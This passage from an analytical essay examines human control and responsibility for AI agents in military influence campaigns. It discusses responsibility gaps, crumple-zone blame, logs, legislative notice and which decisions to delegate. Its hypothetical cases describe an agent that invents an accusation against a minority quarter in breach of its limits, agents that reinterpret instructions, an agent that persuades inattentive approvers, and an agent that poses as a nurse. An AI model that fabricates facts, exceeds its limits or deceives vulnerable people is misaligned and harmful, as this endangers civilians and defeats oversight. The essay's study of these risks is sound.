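DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to stop using the phrase "human in the loop." His four objections all apply to the captain.

The boundary of a loop is arbitrary. His example is a car that keeps its own distance from the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if the loop includes switching the system on, but only on the loop if it covers just speed and distance. Similarly, a captain who approves a template is in the loop for the template but outside the loop for each message the agent makes from that template, so a spokesman could truthfully describe her either way.

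The phrase "in the loop" also sets no minimum for what the person does. It covers both someone who understands the situation and someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on. DiNapoli cites an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Its operator has moments to press a button.

His third objection is that the phrase draws attention to the last person involved and away from everyone who shaped the choice earlier. In 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but civilian investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering had made the crew's mistakes more likely. Similarly, if a captain approves a bad post from a screen that hides the original comment, the screen is part of the cause, even if only the captain is blamed.

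Finally, he thinks the phrase puts the machine at the centre and describes people by where they stand in relation to it. He would start from human command and treat the machine as a tool.

In place of the loop, he proposes that control is generally meaningful if a person "maintains the ability to understand and shape" a system's outcomes. People can do this when they design and test the system, operate it, and supervise it. Less involvement at one stage calls for more at another. He rejects the idea that a person must recheck everything the machine has done, comparing that person to a conductor, who doesn't need to play every instrument.

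DiNapoli applies this standard only to targeting. He makes no claim about how much control other military uses of AI need, and he lists public affairs among the more mundane ones. The standard has a weak point when applied to influence campaigns, where feedback can be slow. A conductor hears the whole orchestra, and the supervisor in DiNapoli's example, who directs a swarm of drones, learns immediately when some of them go wrong. The captain may not learn for weeks how residents took a message. Testing can't fully make up for this delay, because what a town will find offensive tonight may depend on something that happened this afternoon.

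Kosack and Krüger, who apply meaningful human control to defence against disinformation, set a stricter standard. They argue that a person who decides only when and how to use an AI system doesn't have meaningful control, and that formal control may fall short if the person lacks the competence, information or psychological capacity to use it. Their view suits messages better. An officer who helped to test the agent in March has shaped its reply to the woman about her brother, but she isn't controlling that reply if she is asleep when the agent sends it.

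### What imperfect approval still adds

Someone who accepts all four objections can still want a person to approve messages, because a reviewer who misses many errors may be useful in other ways. DiNapoli cites a list of nine roles that the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Kaminski and Price found for people in automated decisions. These include correcting errors, slowing the process down, stopping it in an emergency, and being accountable for the result. DiNapoli uses the list to make a different point, that "human in the loop" can mean almost anything, even a person who is there only to keep a job.

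Approval delays publication. If every reply waits ten minutes for the captain, a rumour that breaks in the meantime can still change what the force publishes, even if she reads badly. Approval also leaves a record of who released which version and when. Without that record, an investigator would have to rely on the agent's own account. A person can also object, as General Jonathan Vance did when he stopped the Canadian pandemic campaign. An agent might refuse too, but it can't resign or speak to a parliamentary inquiry.

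These benefits are real but smaller than they sound. A program could impose the ten-minute delay and keep the record without any reviewer. A person is needed only to object, and must understand enough to do so and have the rank to be heard. State Department officials understood the vaccine campaign in the Philippines very well, but the military went ahead with it anyway.

Poor approval can also do harm if others rely on it. A commander who believes that an officer checks every post may let the agent write about subjects he would otherwise have kept from it. Mitchell and her colleagues also warn that developers may use approvals as training data. If a tired captain approves whatever reads smoothly, the next version of the agent learns to write smoothly enough to get that approval.

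The best way to test whether an approval step works is to plant errors for the reviewer to catch, which Mitchell et al. also recommend. Headquarters could add twenty faulty posts to a week's queue, with software that blocks them from publication whatever the reviewer decides. Catching eighteen would show that her approval is a meaningful check. If she catches only six, the force should cut her workload or stop using the agent for that subject, and until then it shouldn't tell anyone that a human controls the messages. People from the region would have to write the faulty posts, because an officer who doesn't recognize a local insult can't plant one. The faults would also need to change often, or reviewers would learn to spot the planted ones and let the others through.

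## Who answers for a message no person wrote

Even a careful reviewer misses some bad messages, and an agent that works within limits sends many messages that nobody reads first. If one of those messages gets someone killed, everyone involved can truthfully say they did not write it. Some philosophers conclude that there may be nobody to blame for the death.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

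Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine answers for what it does. But nobody can reliably predict what a learning machine will do, so Matthias thought it would be unfair to hold its maker or operator responsible. Society could then either do without such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept harms for which no one is responsible.

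Applied to a message, the argument runs like this:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody controlled or foresaw this message.
3. So nobody deserves blame for the harm it did.

Premise 1 is hard to reject. Few people would blame a driver whose brakes failed without warning the day after a mechanic checked them.

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, gives a reason to think premise 2 is true of agents built on language models. Such an agent breaks an instruction into smaller goals, reorders them as circumstances change, and interprets new information in light of its stored memory. An agent told to calm a town might adopt the goal of answering whatever question is making people angriest, which no commander or developer asked for. Davidovic concludes that neither the commander's intent nor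 the developer's could adequately explain the outcome. She is writing about agents that help choose targets, but the mechanism would be the same in an agent that writes replies.

However, premise 2 is true only of the exact message, which nobody foresaw. Anyone who has used a language model could foresee that it would eventually make something up. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), legal responsibility for a machine's failure depends on which risks people could foresee and what precautions they took. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares AI to dogs, which can injure people but can't be liable, so the law can hold people such as their owners liable instead. An owner who lets out a dog that has bitten before can be liable without knowing whom it would bite next.

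People seldom have complete control of anything they answer for. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control of an agent, but somebody still decided to switch it on, and somebody decided which subjects it could discuss.

A gap in blame remains where people took every reasonable precaution. Suppose a force tests its agent on 5,000 questions and finds no invented facts. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 5,000, or nearly two invented facts in a night of 3,000 replies. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller would accept some harms of this kind, just as we accept that a well-built bridge occasionally collapses without anyone being to blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) agree that some gaps in blame are tolerable,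 but object that we know what reasonable care means for bridges and don't yet know what it means for AI.

Simpson and Müller also require a technology to minimise the risk to each person involved, as well as the total risk. That requirement would be hard for an influence campaign to meet, because its risks may fall on people who gain nothing from it and don't know it exists.

### Commanders, partners and institutions

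The simplest reply to the argument is that the commander who authorised the system answers for what it does. This fits military custom, but authorising a system does not always make the commander blameworthy. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, sets three conditions for moral responsibility: the commander must be free to decide, understand the circumstances, and be able to act on the decision. A commander who was given only the facts that suited somebody else's agenda fails the second condition, but may still owe an explanation.

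Another reply spreads responsibility more widely. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes the view that an AI system and a group of people often jointly carry out what the system "does", so users and developers can both be responsible. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, calls this kind of joint action "distributed agency". She argues that decisions arise from the interaction between people and machines, and that either can have more influence. Time pressure and too much data both increase the machine's influence.

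Distributed agency describes well how a reply to a resident comes about, but it doesn't settle who was at fault. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for agents may become so diffuse that it stops being effective. This is a real danger if people treat blame as a fixed amount, so that ten participants each bear a tenth of it. But a commander who ignored a warning and a company that hid a fault are each fully to blame for what they did, however many others were involved.

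Institutions can also owe answers when no individual is guilty. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci separate four kinds of responsibility that the original argument ran together:

- *culpability*, or deserving blame for a wrong;
- *moral accountability*, the duty to explain one's actions to other people;
- *public accountability*, the duty of officials to explain themselves to a body that can question and judge them;
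- *active responsibility*, the duty to prevent harm in the first place.

A defence ministry can explain what its agent did, answer questions in parliament and compensate the victims without anyone having to prove that an officer was careless. Victims may value this more than a conviction. But the ministry's responsibility can't fully replace personal blame because, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out, people who can always escape blame have less reason to be careful.

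### The moral crumple zone

The public is unlikely to decide that nobody was responsible. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which people still tended to hold humans causally responsible when an AI had chosen the means and carried them out. The experiments show whom people blame, but people may blame the wrong person.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the nearest human operator in a complex automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the operator can absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

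Her main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the system contained too much water. The control room had no gauge that measured the amount of water directly, and the indicator they used instead was misleading. Managers had also ignored persistent trouble with clogged filters. Yet a presidential commission wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor.

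In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors. The pilots also made serious mistakes, but American headlines focused on those mistakes, and the articles left the sensors until the second half.

In Elish's counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also couldn't see that anything was wrong. She therefore expects crumple zones to form soon after a well-publicised accident, especially if the operator could see some sign of trouble but lacked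 the information or authority to deal with it. She chose these cases to illustrate her idea, so they don't show how often crumple zones form.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) discusses the reverse worry, that AI systems become "responsibility shields", which absorb blame that belongs to people. A headquarters could shift blame both ways at once by disciplining the officer on duty and telling reporters that the software malfunctioned.

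### The invented internet shop

Suppose the force in the forged-video case lets an agent answer comments under its signed denial. The agent's instructions limit it to confirmed facts and forbid it to discuss how soldiers treat detainees. At 1:40 a.m. a resident asks who made the video. Technicians have not traced it, but the agent replies that they traced it to an internet shop in the brickworks quarter, where most of the town's religious minority live. At 2:30 the captain on duty sees residents repeating the claim and stops the agent, but by 4:00 a crowd has burned a dozen houses in the quarter and killed two people.

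| Who | What they could have known | What record would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| The captain on duty | That the claim was false, if she saw it in time | What her screen displayed and when, her workload, her orders on stopping the agent |
| The general who approved the agent | How often it invented facts in tests, and that the town was tense | The approval file, with the test results and warnings he received |
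| The major who wrote the limits | That residents would ask who made the video, and that naming a culprit was dangerous | Drafts of the limits, comments from lawyers and local experts, the list of test questions |
| The contractor that supplied the agent | Its error rate, and faults that other customers had reported | Test reports, version history, letters to the buyer |
| The state | Whatever its officials knew, and whether it had any rules for such agents | Policies, authorisations, and decisions on staff and money |

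The captain is most likely to become the crumple zone and take the blame for the system's failure. She was the last person near the message, and she was logged as on duty for 50 minutes while the false claim spread. But she had no technician to ask, and if the agent sent 200 replies an hour, she had only 18 seconds to check each one. She deserves serious blame only if she noticed the claim and let it stand. Automation bias might explain why she trusted the reply, and the officers who put her in charge of that queue should have allowed for that bias.

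The general had more control. If the test report showed that three answers in a thousand contained an invented fact, he should have expected about nine in a night of 3,000 replies. He couldn't have known which nine, but he could have asked what would happen if one of them contained a false accusation. If his staff had removed the error rate from his summary, they would bear most of the blame.

It would still be hard to convict the general of a crime. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules that make commanders criminally liable for what their forces do. In the 2004 appeal of the Bosnian Croat commander Tihomir Blaškić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required that the commander have had information that put him on notice of offences. Knowing of some risk, however low, was not enough. The statute of the International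 Criminal Court is stricter, because it also covers military commanders who "should have known". But both rules apply only to crimes by people under the commander's control, and the general did not control the crowd.

The major's mistake was the easiest to avoid. One of the first things people ask about a forged video is who made it, and a colleague who knew the town could have predicted whom they would suspect. Another rule, telling the agent not to discuss who was responsible, might have prevented the reply. If the major wrote the limits in ten minutes because the general wanted the agent running by midnight, the drafts and their timestamps would show it.

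The contractor's responsibility depends on what it disclosed. If it told the force about the error rate, the decision to go ahead was the general's. If it changed the model the day before without saying so, the force had tested a different product. These facts can be hard to obtain because companies protect their methods from competitors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's account of private contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the software that some American states used to allocate welfare benefits.

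The state's responsibility is legally the simplest in one respect, because under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's armed forces is the conduct of the state, whether an officer or a program wrote the reply. Victims would still have to show that the reply broke an international obligation, and the governments in a multinational force might dispute whose agent the program was.

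If the contractor ran the agent, a court might apply a test that is much harder to meet. According to Malik and colleagues, a state can finance, equip and plan a non-state group's operation and still not control the group enough for the group's acts to count as the state's own. A government that outsourced its replies could make its own responsibility harder to prove, unless the contractor held official powers.

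This version has no responsibility gap, because several people could have prevented the deaths with ordinary care. In a harder version, the major forbids any claim about who made the video, a separate program checks every reply, and the tests go well, but the false claim still gets through. Perhaps nobody deserves blame in that case, but the state still owes the quarter an explanation and compensation.

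### What influence adds to the weapons debate

A message has effects only through what its readers do, so other people's choices came between the agent's reply and the deaths. The people who burned the houses are guilty of what they did, and the force's lawyers would blame them first.

The cause is also harder to prove than it would be with a missile. Suppose that on nights like this one, with a shocking video and an angry crowd, violence against the minority breaks out one time in five, and that the false claim raises this to two in five. If the claim never prevents violence that would otherwise have happened, the chance that it caused a particular outbreak is

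(0.4 − 0.2) ÷ 0.4 = 0.5.

A civil court would have to reject the claim if it asked whether the reply more likely than not caused the deaths, even though the reply doubled the danger. In a real case, nobody would know how great the danger was with or without the reply.

Other harms have no obvious victims. If a campaign makes a million people trust a vaccine slightly less, some of them may die, but no family can show that their relative would otherwise have been vaccinated. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* observes that lawsuits over accidents work best where people can trace each harm to somebody.

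A hidden source makes all of this worse. In the example, the force signed its denial, so the people of the quarter know whom to accuse. If the agent had posed as a local newspaper, they would probably blame the newspaper. They could not identify the agent's owner, even though a headquarters was running it. The American campaign against China's vaccine became public only about three years after it ended, when most people could no longer connect what they had read with a decision they had made.

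### Logs that name a person and an authority

A log could link every message to the people behind it. For the reply at 1:40, it should record the question and answer, the model version, the agent's instructions and memory at the time, the officer on duty, the approval that covered the reply, and the person who wrote the limits. A log with only the captain's name would help make her a crumple zone, the person blamed for a failure she had little control over.

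The log should also contain a source for every factual claim. The claim about the internet shop would have had none, or one that didn't exist. A separate program could compare each source with a file of approved documents and hold the reply if it found no match. This wouldn't catch cases where the agent had misread a real document, but it would probably have stopped this reply.

Davidovic doubts that people could oversee such agents, even afterwards, without another AI system, which would have to do its own interpreting. Her objection is strong when an inspector has to search a million old messages for problems. It is weaker when two people have died, because an investigator can start with the message the crowd repeated and read the entries around it.

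Because the log is secret, the people of the quarter won't see it unless the government agrees, and in a hidden campaign they won't know to ask. Secrecy also gives a unit a reason to keep poor records, since a complete log is the best proof that a false newspaper belonged to the army. An inspector outside the unit should therefore receive a copy of the log as the agent works, before anyone knows whether its contents will be embarrassing.

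### Advance control directives

Devitt, who writes about autonomous weapons, proposes that commanders think through their decisions beforehand and sign an "advance control directive" recording them. She models it on the medical directives in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Before signing, the commander would rehearse with the system in simulations that slow down fast events, and consult lawyers, technical experts and people with operational experience.

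The directive would describe the system, the conditions in which it may work, the missions it may carry out and the law that applies. It would also cover the commander's goals and attitude to risk, the division of responsibility between manufacturer and commander, safety procedures, plans for recovering damaged equipment, and the records to keep. Most of this suits an influence agent, but the directive would need a plan for correcting false posts instead of one for recovering damaged equipment.

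The rehearsal would help the general more than the paperwork would. If colleagues from the region had spent an afternoon playing angry residents, one of them would very probably have asked who made the video. The signed directive would show afterwards whether the general had considered that question.

Devitt acknowledges a weakness in her model. Medical directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways that patients didn't imagine when they signed. She hopes that machines will do better, since an autonomous system can't change its mind or depart from the actions a commander has authorised. That may be true of a torpedo, but an agent built on a language model can reinterpret its instructions, and has done so in tests. A directive for such an agent is therefore better evidence of what the commander intended than of what the agent will do.

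Secrecy can harm both the preparation and the later inquiry. The person who best understands the brickworks quarter may be a teacher who lives there but has no security clearance. If she is excluded, the experts who are consulted may all overlook the same danger. If the only copy of the directive is in the general's safe, someone could rewrite it after the riot, so another office should hold a dated copy.

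### Notifying legislatures

A legislature can question the people who approved a campaign without proving that anyone committed a crime. Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify an oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous system for offensive cyber operations that could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would describe the operation's scope and foreseeable side effects, and confirm that officials had assessed whether the harm was proportionate. Committee members could question the reviewers behind closed doors, because a false account is harder to keep up in person than on paper. The proposal covers cyber weapons, but a committee could ask for the same information about an influence agent.

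The researchers examined oversight bodies in six democracies and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. Many of the laws that let legislators see secret material also bar them from reviewing current operations. Australia's committee may not review particular operations, whether past, present or proposed. In Britain, the committee and the prime minister must both be satisfied that an operation is over before the committee can review it. The researchers scored the laws themselves and checked their work with three runs of a language model. That is weak confirmation, but the Australian and British restrictions are clear from the statutes.

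The possible exception is the American intelligence committees, but only for covert action, which generally excludes clandestine military influence because of section 1631. The defence committees receive the 48-hour notice of new plans for psychological operations, but each notice covers a whole plan. If a unit later has an AI agent answer comments instead of officers, it might decide that the plan's scope hasn't changed and not report the switch.

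Notice after 72 hours, or even 48, would have given people outside the army a record before the arguments about blame began. It would have come too late to save anyone in the brickworks quarter, where people died within four hours of midnight.

Legislators often prefer to wait for complaints, because looking for problems themselves takes time and brings them little benefit. Waiting doesn't work for hidden influence, since people who don't know that a government has deceived them can't complain. A notice to legislators could replace the missing complaint, provided the law requires one whenever officials authorise an agent. If the law requires notice only after officials formally decide that the agent qualifies, they can avoid giving it by never making that decision.

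Canada's law offers a workable compromise on secrecy. A minister can block a committee from reviewing a current operation if the review would do harm, but must give reasons and lift the block when the operation ends. Malik and colleagues would add a duty to hand over the authorisation at the start. In the video case, the committee would eventually learn what the general knew and who wrote the limits, but the people of the quarter would still learn only what the government agreed to publish.

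## Which decisions may be delegated

In the invented case of the internet shop, the general approved the agent with a single decision when he should have decided separately which tasks to delegate. His approval let the agent choose which comments to answer, what to say about roads and gate times, and whom to blame for the video. Only the claim about who made the video led to deaths. The general could have had an officer handle questions of blame and still let the agent answer questions about roads.

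Autonomy is better set for each decision than for a whole system. Van Diggelen and colleagues took a similar approach to risk after workshops with ten experts in Adelaide in May 2024. They divided hostile and defensive campaigns into functions and rated the risk of each separately. For example, they rated teaching people to recognise disinformation as medium risk and taking down posts as high risk. They call the ratings initial ideas, and a headquarters would still have to work out what a person does at each step.

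### Five roles for a person

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, offer a vocabulary for this. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers meant it to work without its user, and they name five levels after the user's role:

- *Operator.* The person plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- *Collaborator.* Both plan and carry out tasks, and the person can take over the agent's part at any time.
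- *Consultant.* The agent leads and asks for the person's knowledge and preferences.
- *Approver.* The agent works alone and turns to the person only when it gets stuck or is about to do something consequential.
- *Observer.* The agent does everything. The person can read a log and use an emergency off-switch.

The level of autonomy is a design choice, separate from the agent's ability. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with one agent that gets the same request, for a report on the economic effects of generative AI, at all five levels. When the user is a consultant, the agent might ask what the report should contain. When the user is an approver, it picks a format and asks for confirmation. In the forged-video case, the agent would ask a captain acting as consultant, "What matters most to the people at the gate?", but would show an approver a finished denial to approve or reject. Both are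 in the loop, but the consultant has far more influence over the message.

Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI agent, so an "approver" in their sense does not have to be human. A headquarters that adopts their terms should specify that the approver must be a person.

They also propose certificates in which an outside body states the highest level of autonomy an agent may have in a given setting. Adding a tool or changing the model would require a new certificate. This would suit the military well if each certificate covered a single decision, because a contractor could not then change the model the day before an operation without a new test.

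The proposed method for measuring an agent's level of autonomy is less convincing. Testers would run the agent without help, then add human involvement until it succeeds often enough, and assign a level based on how much help it needed. This mostly measures ability, which the proposal was meant to separate from autonomy. Even if an agent could write very effective appeals to grieving families without help, that would not be a reason to let it do so.

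### Approving an action and undoing it

A commander's approval doesn't make a message easier to retract. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, treat approval and reversibility as separate matters. Designers decide who must authorise an action, but whether anyone can undo it depends on the action itself. A draft is easy to discard, while a payment or an official filing is hard to reverse.

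One recommendation is "write staging", in which the agent produces only drafts and a separate step makes them final. An agent could then prepare 3,000 replies overnight without a resident seeing any of them. Another recommendation is that an agent working with less supervision should have fewer powers. An agent that can read comments but cannot post could safely run until morning.

One of their examples shows how easily designers can overestimate reversibility. A public office uses an agent to sort incoming documents and email each one to the responsible department. Safin and Balta count the email as reversible, partly because staff who receive a misdirected document can correct the error. Those staff know their own work and have a reason to send the document back. But a resident who reads in the force's reply that the forged video came from an internet shop cannot tell that this is wrong.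 She may repeat it to her neighbours, and she will still believe it even if the force deletes the reply an hour later.

### Judgements and choices

Some decisions have no correct answer that a tester could compare with the machine's answer. *From Exploitation to Augmentation* (Kox, van Riemsdijk and Kerstholt, 2024) separates inference-based decisions from value-based ones. In an inference-based decision, people combine clues to judge the facts, such as what an enemy will do next. In a value-based decision, they weigh the consequences of several options, as when a commander balances a mission's success against the risk to civilians. Kox and colleagues think AI can help with both kinds of decision, but a person should make the value-based ones.

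One argument for leaving value-based decisions to humans is that AI doesn't take context into account. This argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now, since current models use a good deal of context. A more lasting reason is that facts alone can't settle a value-based decision, so someone has to defend it to the people it affects.

People can also choose badly. Kox and colleagues note that people tend to put short-term goals ahead of long-term ones. A commander facing a crowd outside the base, for example, may approve any statement that would disperse it that night. Software could help by showing the commander how the statement might look in a month, while leaving the decision to him.

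The division blurs when the staff choose an audience. Suppose they ask the software which residents the denial would most easily persuade to stay at home. It predicts that the denial would persuade 50 in every 1,000 young men near the gate, 120 in every 1,000 of their parents, and 200 in every 1,000 people with missing relatives, who read everything about detainees. Following this ranking would mean aiming the campaign at frightened families. Each prediction is an inference and may be right, but the staff had already made a value judgment when they asked who was easiest to persuade, because they could have asked who was most likely to get hurt.

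As a practical test, a person should make any decision on which two well-informed officers could disagree even if they agreed on all the facts. When officers choose an audience, software can make the predictions, but the officers should decide what it predicts and what to do with the results.

### Six criteria

The following criteria combine these distinctions with the harms in earlier cases.

1. *Reversibility.* Can the force undo the effect of the action as well as the action itself? It can discard a draft, but it can't recall an accusation that people are already acting on.

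2. *Value judgement.* Could informed people who agree on the facts still disagree about the decision?

3. *Deception.* Whom would the action mislead? Armies deceive enemy troops routinely. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls making a fake radio call from a command post in Pokrovsk, Ukraine, because Russian forces were listening. Small Wars Journal's *Deception on the Transparent Battlefield* (2025) expects future wars to require more military deception, and points to the American bombers that hid the time and place of their strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither case involves lying to a town about who is talking to it, which is much harder to justify.

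4. *Vulnerability of the audience.* Are the recipients grieving, frightened or at risk of arrest? Kox and colleagues describe "hypernudging", in which software learns people's preferences and weaknesses and uses them to steer later choices. They regard it as manipulation.

5. *Escalation.* Could the message lead a government or an armed group to use force?

6. *Spread to the force's own public.* Is the message likely to reach voters at home and mislead them? American law mainly restricts what the military designs to influence Americans, but a headquarters should also consider what is likely to happen.

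Software should make a decision alone only if the decision raises no serious concern under any of the six criteria. Averaging the ratings would hide one very bad rating among five good ones. The criteria apply only to software that has passed tests on the task. A program that can't count comments correctly, for example, shouldn't be used even when the stakes are low.

Escalation will be the hardest risk for a local headquarters to judge. Breaking Defense (2026), in a sponsored post, quotes Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, as saying that adversaries could use AI in ways that "compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks". The Cipher Brief's *The Next Battlefield Is Perception, Not Territory*, an opinion essay, adds that officials who react to synthetic signals may become more likely to escalate without meaning to. Neither source provides measurements,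 but the danger is plausible. If an agent tells a resident that a neighbouring state made the forged video, that state's government may read the reply as an official accusation. A captain can't predict how that government will react, so any message that names another government should go to a higher headquarters.

### The criteria applied to the forged video

The placements in this table are this reference's own analysis. They use Feng and colleagues' roles, with a human in each one.

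| Decision | Person's role | What the software may do | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Operator | Look up facts on request | The facts can't settle whether calm tonight matters more than the colonel's name |
| Target audience | Collaborator | Estimate who is angry and who else will see the message | The people who are easiest to persuade may be the most vulnerable |
| Theme and truthfulness | Collaborator | Compare each claim with a file of confirmed facts | A true claim can still mislead, which takes judgement to notice |
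| Declared or hidden source | Operator | Look up the rules | Hiding the source would deceive civilians and perhaps voters at home |
| Wording | Consultant | Write drafts and ask about doubtful words | The force can discard a draft if a native speaker finds a fault |
| Release | Approver | Prepare the message and wait | People may act on a message as soon as it appears |
| Replies | Approver for new claims and anything about blame, deaths or detainees; observer for answers that officers have already approved | Post the approved answers and hold the rest | The force can quickly correct a wrong gate time, but not a false accusation |
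| Assessment, and whether to continue | Observer for counting; operator for the decision to continue | Count views and pause new messages | Counting is easy to check, but whether the campaign is worth its risks is a value judgement |

The human role in wording is the most debatable assignment. Replacing "detainee" with "hostage" can change a message's meaning, so some officers would want to work on the text as collaborators rather than consultants. The consultant's role is enough only because another person reads the draft before release. Without that check, the force would have to supervise the wording more closely.

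The rule in the row on replies works only if the software sorts questions correctly. The force could make sorting errors less harmful by letting the agent post only answers that officers have approved word for word. The force would still have to test whether the agent gives the right answer to each question.

Approvers also need protection from the agent. Feng and colleagues ask whether an agent with the wrong aims could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. One precaution would be to prevent the agent from arguing for its own drafts in the approval queue.

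### Flagging hostile accounts

Kosack and Krüger propose an early-warning system for disinformation that assigns each step to either software or a person. Software tags suspicious posts, collects data about the accounts, and looks for patterns typical of a coordinated campaign. A person can redirect the search towards neglected regions and decides whether a campaign exists. If it does, the software sends the alert. The system is only a concept, but the division is sensible because a tag that only an analyst sees has little effect on the post's author.

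When software flags an account as hostile, the force's response may seriously harm the account's author. Suppose the software checks 100,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are hostile, and it finds 95 per cent of the hostile ones but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. It flags 950 hostile accounts and 1,980 innocent ones, so about two in three flagged accounts belong to ordinary people. Van Diggelen and colleagues rate detection itself as high risk because such errors can fall mostly on minorities.

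After a man stabbed shoppers in Sydney in April 2024, accounts with antisemitic and pro-Kremlin histories helped spread a false accusation that named an innocent student as the attacker. The student's name appeared in 72,000 posts, but many of those were trying to refute the accusation, and some people who had repeated it later apologised. A filter that looked only for his name would not have distinguished the posts that accused him from those that defended him.

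Software can flag accounts, but a person should review each flag before anyone reports the account to a platform or identifies it to a government that could arrest its owner. Setting the cut-off for a flag is a value judgement, because a stricter cut-off flags fewer innocent people but misses more hostile accounts.

### A correction within seconds

AI-generated images of the US aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln* on fire appeared within hours of the American and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. The images had millions of views before US Central Command had drafted a denial, according to *Iran Is Building the Disinformation Architecture of the Future*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief.

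The Navy knows whether its own ship is burning. Officers could approve a signed denial in advance and let software publish it when images of a burning ship spread and the ship's latest report confirms that there is no fire. The denial would be true and openly attributed, and publishing it would require no value judgement at the time. But if an opponent tampered with the report, the Navy's official account might deny a real fire, which would damage its credibility for a long time. The denial should also reveal nothing about the ship's position, since opponents might publish fake images to provoke an answer.

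Few corrections are that simple. In the forged-video case, headquarters knows where the colonel was, so software could publish that fact at once if officers had already approved the wording. Headquarters doesn't know who made the video or what the colonel's soldiers did on other days, so the software could answer those questions only with an approved holding reply.

Even a true correction can hurt someone. An automatic post clearing the Sydney student would have shown his name to people who had never heard the accusation. An officer should therefore approve each correction about a private person before it is posted.

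### An offer of surrender

Suppose a message tells enemy soldiers to cross a certain bridge unarmed between six and eight in the morning. If the agent names the wrong bridge, or nobody has told the gunners, soldiers who trusted the message may die. The offer is honest and may save lives, but an error can't be undone, and that is reason enough to require human approval.

Waiting for approval can also get people killed. Suppose a soldier writes at 5:40 that the bridge is blocked and asks whether he can use the ford. He may not have half an hour to wait. But an instant answer would help him only if the guns covering the ford held their fire, and an AI agent can't guarantee that. The force should have an officer in direct contact with those units run the channel, and use software to translate messages and move urgent questions to the top of the queue. Such questions need what Safin and Balta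 call a checkpoint, a pause for approval that occurs every time, regardless of the agent's confidence.

Ruses can make such offers less credible. A fake radio call may be lawful and useful, but soldiers who learn that the force fills their channels with machine-made deceptions have less reason to believe it when it says the bridge is safe. Someone has to weigh that loss of trust before approving the ruse.

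### A private conversation with a false friend

Suppose an agent poses as a nurse and talks for weeks with the woman whose brother is missing, to keep her away from the gate. It says nothing false about the war, and an officer approves every line.

Even with the approvals, the main problem remains that the woman doesn't know she is talking to a foreign army's machine. Van Diggelen and colleagues list four marks of manipulation: bypassing conscious decisions, hiding content or intent, exploiting a weakness, and obstructing people's own goals. The false nurse hides its intent and exploits the woman's fear for her brother. Van Diggelen and colleagues class messages of this kind as extreme risk, their most serious category.

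Supporters of such conversations could say that some people can't safely be seen talking to a foreign military. That risk justifies a private channel, but the force could hide the conversation from the police and still tell the woman who she is talking to.

They could also say that undercover officers use the same deception. This is a better argument, and it means the case against the agent can't rest on deception alone. But a human officer can maintain only a few false friendships, while an agent could maintain ten thousand, and nobody at headquarters would know most of the people involved. A human officer may also notice that the woman is in danger, and his superiors can discipline him if he ignores it.

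A force should not let an agent hold conversations like this with civilians, even if a person approves each line. It could still offer residents an AI assistant that tells them it is an AI and who runs it. The conversation experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues don't show how much this disclosure would reduce persuasion, because the participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

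### A machine that can stop the campaign

In the internet-shop case, the captain stopped the agent 50 minutes after its false claim. A separate program that checked for accusations against named places could have paused the agent within a minute. Pausing is usually easier to reverse than publishing, so a machine may pause an agent on weaker evidence. Safin and Balta would also let the agent stop itself when it is unsure or outside its scope, although that depends on the agent recognising its own limits.

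Opponents could exploit this power. Kosack and Krüger warn of decoy attacks, in which someone imitates a disinformation campaign to trigger false alerts. The same tactic could silence an official account during a riot. Residents might also read a sudden silence after the question about the village as an admission. On the surrender channel, someone could die because a question went unanswered.

The machine should therefore be able to hold new messages but not delete those that officers have already published. It should call an officer immediately and, on the surrender channel, transfer the conversation to her without a break. Only a person should restart the campaign, because an opponent who could make the software stop might also be able to restart it.

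### Four positions

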